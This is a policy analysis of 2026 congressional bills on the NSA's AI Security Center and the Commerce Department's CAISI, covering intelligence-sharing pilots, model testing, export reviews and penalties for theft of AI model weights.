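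A supporter of guidance could reply that companies and governments need to know what good security looks like before anyone can require it. The Defense Department could write the NSA's advice into its contracts, and section 1513 of the same defense law already orders the department to develop security requirements for buying AI. States could also cite the advice when enforcing laws like Illinois's. This argument is persuasive only if the NSA produces guidance specific enough to use. It also applies equally to the playbook, which would not have bound companies either, since the obligations that Congress removed in 2025 were on the NSA.

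Voluntary cooperation also depends on companies' willingness to tell the government about attacks. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the 2015 law that set up a voluntary system for sharing cyberthreat information had expired in January. Congress had not renewed it in the defense law but was considering whether to do so.

Another objection concerns the NSA itself, which breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones and so can have reasons to keep a security flaw secret. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, many cryptographers concluded that the agency had planted a weakness in a standard for generating random numbers, and NIST later withdrew the method. The NSA also discloses little about its own use of AI. FedScoop reports that the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2024 to obtain the agency's studies and plans on the subject.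 *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's behind-the-scenes efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". If the comparison is fair, companies may find it hard to treat the NSA's advice as optional.

The best reply is that the NSA knows about state hackers. An office such as CAISI may have easier relations with developers, but it would still need the NSA's intelligence to advise them on the most capable attackers. Section 6601 also lets the NSA bring in other agencies, researchers and companies, who could catch bad advice before the NSA issues it. Independent experts can also check unclassified guidance once it is published, but developers would have to rely much more on the agency's word when guidance is classified.

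## The 2026 House bill to expand the center

The House Intelligence Committee addressed the AI Security Center again in its authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 9624. The version introduced on July 9, 2026 mostly authorized money. BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists $591 million for an account managed by the director of national intelligence, $514 million for the CIA's retirement fund, and further amounts in a classified schedule. The committee added the substantive provisions at a closed markup on July 20 and approved the amended bill by voice vote.

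According to the House Intelligence Committee's summary, the amended bill would "codify and expand the role" of the center and "strengthen requirements for greater information sharing on AI threats and safety". The summary gives no further detail on either subject, such as new duties or powers for the center, or whether the information-sharing requirements would apply to the agencies, to AI companies or to both. The committee has also released the amended bill's unclassified text. Federal News Network's article *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* quotes from that text and covers the spy agencies' own use of AI, but not the provisions on the center. The summary alone does not show whether Crawford has revived any part of the playbook he proposed in 2025.

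Two other items in the summary concern the agencies' own use of AI. The bill would create a chief AI officer to advise the director of national intelligence and lead AI adoption across the 18 intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, director under Biden, appointed such an officer, but the post is not established in law and may now be vacant, according to Federal News Network. The bill would also increase funding for frontier models, the most capable ones available, according to the summary, but the unclassified text gives no figures.

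### What "codify" could add

Congress already established the center by law in 2024, so it isn't clear what is left to codify. Strictly, to codify a provision is to place it in the United States Code, which arranges permanent federal laws by subject. The Senate's 2027 bill cites Code numbers for several laws it would amend but none for section 6504, which suggests that the center has no section there. Adding one would make the law easier to find and amend but no more binding, because a provision in an annual act has the same legal force.

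A new statute could still extend the ban on closing the center, which expires on December 23, 2027, or make it permanent. It could also update the law to reflect the center's new name and any change the NSA's reorganization makes to its place in the agency. Congress could also set a minimum staff or budget, the protection that the 2024 law most clearly lacks. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether H.R. 9624 does any of this, and "codify" may just be a loose term for amending the existing law.

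### The Senate's plan to share intelligence

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its own bill, S. 4615, to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Section 701 of that bill, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the NSA 180 days to start a three-year pilot program, run by the center, to share intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to exploit or steal from them.

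The program would cover break-ins, sabotage, supply chain attacks and the use of American models for foreign hacking or influence campaigns. It would also cover techniques that "extract a model's technical capabilities" to build or improve a foreign model without permission, a description that fits distillation. Because it would apply to any "foreign entity of concern", the NSA could warn a developer about a Chinese company without first deciding whether the Chinese government was behind it. That question remains an obstacle under section 6601.

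Much intelligence cannot be shared with companies in its original form because it may reveal how the NSA obtained it. Section 701 would therefore require procedures for rewriting it or lowering its classification. One method is the tear line, a mark in a report below which the text is safe to share more widely. The NSA could also brief company employees who hold security clearances. It could meet with companies one at a time or bring several together, which would be useful against distillation campaigns that spread their requests across developers.

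The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot's recipients as frontier AI developers, but the bill's definition also requires them to supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A small laboratory with valuable research but no government contract would be ineligible, and a supplier that lost its contracts would lose its eligibility. The definition also requires a recipient to be "a United States citizen", which is odd because the program is mainly for companies.

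Companies could decline to take part, and those that joined would not have to report attacks to the government. Their main duty would be to keep the intelligence secret. They could use it only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity, and could share it only with intelligence agencies and other eligible companies unless the NSA allowed more. In return, information they gave the government would be exempt from public records laws and would keep its trade secret protection. The section does not protect them from lawsuits over what they share.

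The bill would also bar the NSA from choosing participants in a way that gave one company a commercial advantage, or excluding a company for its political views. Most importantly, the program could not "establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. The NSA could tell a developer that a foreign service was trying to steal its weights, but it would need another authority, such as section 6601, to give general advice on protecting them.

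### The test bed and other Senate provisions

Section 704 would bring back the voluntary research test bed that negotiators removed in 2024. The new version emphasizes testing before release and would require the NSA to share guidance based on the tests so that developers could fix weaknesses voluntarily. This would give developers a better reason to participate than the 2024 plan did. But the bill still relies on resources from Biden's revoked executive order, so the NSA might have to find computers elsewhere.

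Section 710 addresses a conflict of interest inside the NSA. When agencies discover a flaw in a product, they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for their own operations. The NSA would have 90 days to assess whether this process works for flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft. If the NSA's director found it inadequate and thought that such flaws deserved review, the NSA would have to set up a suitable procedure within another 30 days. Developers would have more reason to trust the NSA if they knew about such reviews, though the section doesn't require the agency to disclose any particular flaw.

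The bill also covers legal exports. Section 709 would require the intelligence agencies to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants an export license for American model weights, advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, including the risk that the buyer's country would pass the technology on to China or Russia. Because the rule has no exception for minor licenses, it could slow a great deal of ordinary trade.

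Sections 810 and 811 may do more against theft than either of the center's new tasks, because they concern criminal penalties. Under current law, prosecutors charging economic espionage must show that the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government or an organization or agent acting for one. A company counts as such an organization only if the government substantially controls or sponsors it. According to the Senate committee's report, the bill would count any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a Chinese firm stole a developer's weights, prosecutors could then charge it with economic espionage without proving who controlled it. The change would help less against distillation, since a court might doubt that answers a developer sells to the public are trade secrets.

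In the same report, published on August 5, the committee gave a similar job to the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the office under the director of national intelligence that coordinates work against foreign spies. The committee directed both to write a joint strategy for briefing AI vendors and researchers, because it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in such contacts. It suggested faster security clearances, or one-time access to secret information, for leading vendors and researchers.

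The topics for these briefings match the NSA pilot's almost word for word, but the audience is wider and includes academics, nonprofit groups and companies without government contracts. The direction is weaker than a statute, though agencies usually follow such instructions. The direction also encourages using existing information-sharing systems that give companies legal protection, but the main federal law providing such protection lapsed in January 2026.

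### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither intelligence bill has become law. The last action BillTrack50 records for H.R. 9624 is the committee's vote on July 20. Congress usually passes the intelligence act as part of the annual defense bill, so both bills will probably depend on that one.

The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that text with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill, H.R. 8800, but no compromise text. It is therefore unclear whether the final defense bill will include the House committee's plans for the center,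 the Senate's pilot and test bed, or neither.

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the AI provisions in the committee drafts of the defense bills cover autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI and adversaries' AI capabilities. These subjects have little to do with protecting developers' models, so the center's next tasks depend mainly on the talks between the two intelligence committees.

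Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress. Crawford will lead the House committee until then, and Himes is due to replace him because the Democrats won the midterms. If negotiators finish in December, the bill will still be largely Crawford's. Otherwise, Himes will have to introduce a new one, though he could reuse the old text.

The change of party may not affect the center much. The committee approved H.R. 9624 by voice vote after adopting three Democratic amendments, none of which concerned AI security. Himes will still face a decision about the center in his first year. To close it in December 2027, the earliest the law allows, the NSA director would have to notify the committees by late June. Unless Congress acts first, Himes's committee would then have six months to decide whether to stop the closure.

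### Should the NSA or CAISI lead?

While the Intelligence Committee worked on the NSA's center, the House Science Committee advanced a bill for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, and the committee approved it 29–0 a week later. Unlike the NSA's center, CAISI now exists only by decision of the Commerce Department. The bill would establish it in law for the first time.

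The bill would replace "Standards" with "Security" in CAISI's name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call (2026) reported. The government would then have two AI security centers in different departments. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) gave the Commerce Department three months to appoint a director, whose first listed duty was to "evaluate and improve security measures" for AI systems and reduce the risk of misuse. According to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, developers would choose whether to submit models for testing, and the office could not regulate them. The committee's vote was unanimous, but it put off possible changes to CAISI's funding, leaving unsettled how much work the office could do.

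The House and Senate proposals would spread the work among several agencies:

| | NSA pilot, S. 4615 | FBI and counterintelligence center, Senate report | CAISI, H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Share intelligence on foreign threats | Brief companies and collect their observations | Evaluate and improve AI security |
| Who can take part | Suppliers to the military and spy agencies | AI vendors and researchers | Developers that volunteer |
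| Role in standards | Barred from setting them | None stated | Helps write voluntary ones |
| Legal form | Statute | Committee direction | Statute |

The NSA has the stronger claim when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. Suppose a foreign agency has obtained a data center engineer's password and plans to copy a model's weights. The developer may see nothing unusual until the weights have been copied, and CAISI could test the model for months without learning of the plan. The NSA might learn of it by intercepting the agency's communications.

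This advantage is smaller for distillation, where much of the evidence is in the American companies' own records. Developers can see which accounts send unusual requests, and cloud providers and resellers may know who pays for those accounts. The government can help by combining these records, which depends more on the companies' trust than on secret intelligence. The NSA can still add information about the people and companies behind the accounts.

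CAISI has an easier relationship with developers because it already tests their models and has no spying mission. It can publish advice that a small company can use without hiring cleared staff. A developer may also be more willing to show a weakness to CAISI than to an agency that could exploit it.

CAISI has weaknesses too. It depends on other agencies for intelligence, and it belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business. H.R. 9363 also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, which might make the office reluctant to publicize a serious flaw in a leading American model. Because testing would be voluntary, a developer with poor security could decline to take part. The NSA would have the same problem, since neither S. 4615 nor the current law gives it power to inspect a company.

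Dividing the work between the NSA and CAISI seems better than giving it all to one agency. The NSA could warn companies about particular attackers and advise on defending against the most capable ones, while CAISI could test models and write general guidance. The Senate pilot's ban on setting standards fits this division. The two offices can also cooperate without a new law, as they did on the October 2026 guidance.

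The current proposals, however, do not clearly divide the work between the NSA and CAISI. Section 704 would have the NSA test models before release and advise their developers, which is close to CAISI's existing job. The secrecy rule in section 701 is a more serious problem. CAISI is not an intelligence agency or an eligible company, so a developer that received a warning from the NSA could not discuss it with CAISI without the NSA's permission. The NSA could give that permission routinely, but a short amendment naming CAISI's cleared staff as permitted recipients would be more reliable.

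Developers would also need to know whom to call during an attack. Under the Senate's plans, a company could receive warnings about the same Chinese firm from the NSA, the FBI and the counterintelligence center, and still not know which one was responsible for helping it respond. The House Science Committee's official summary, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, lists better coordination across government and industry among the bill's aims. That will be hard unless the intelligence committees, which write the rules for the other three agencies, agree to the same division of work.
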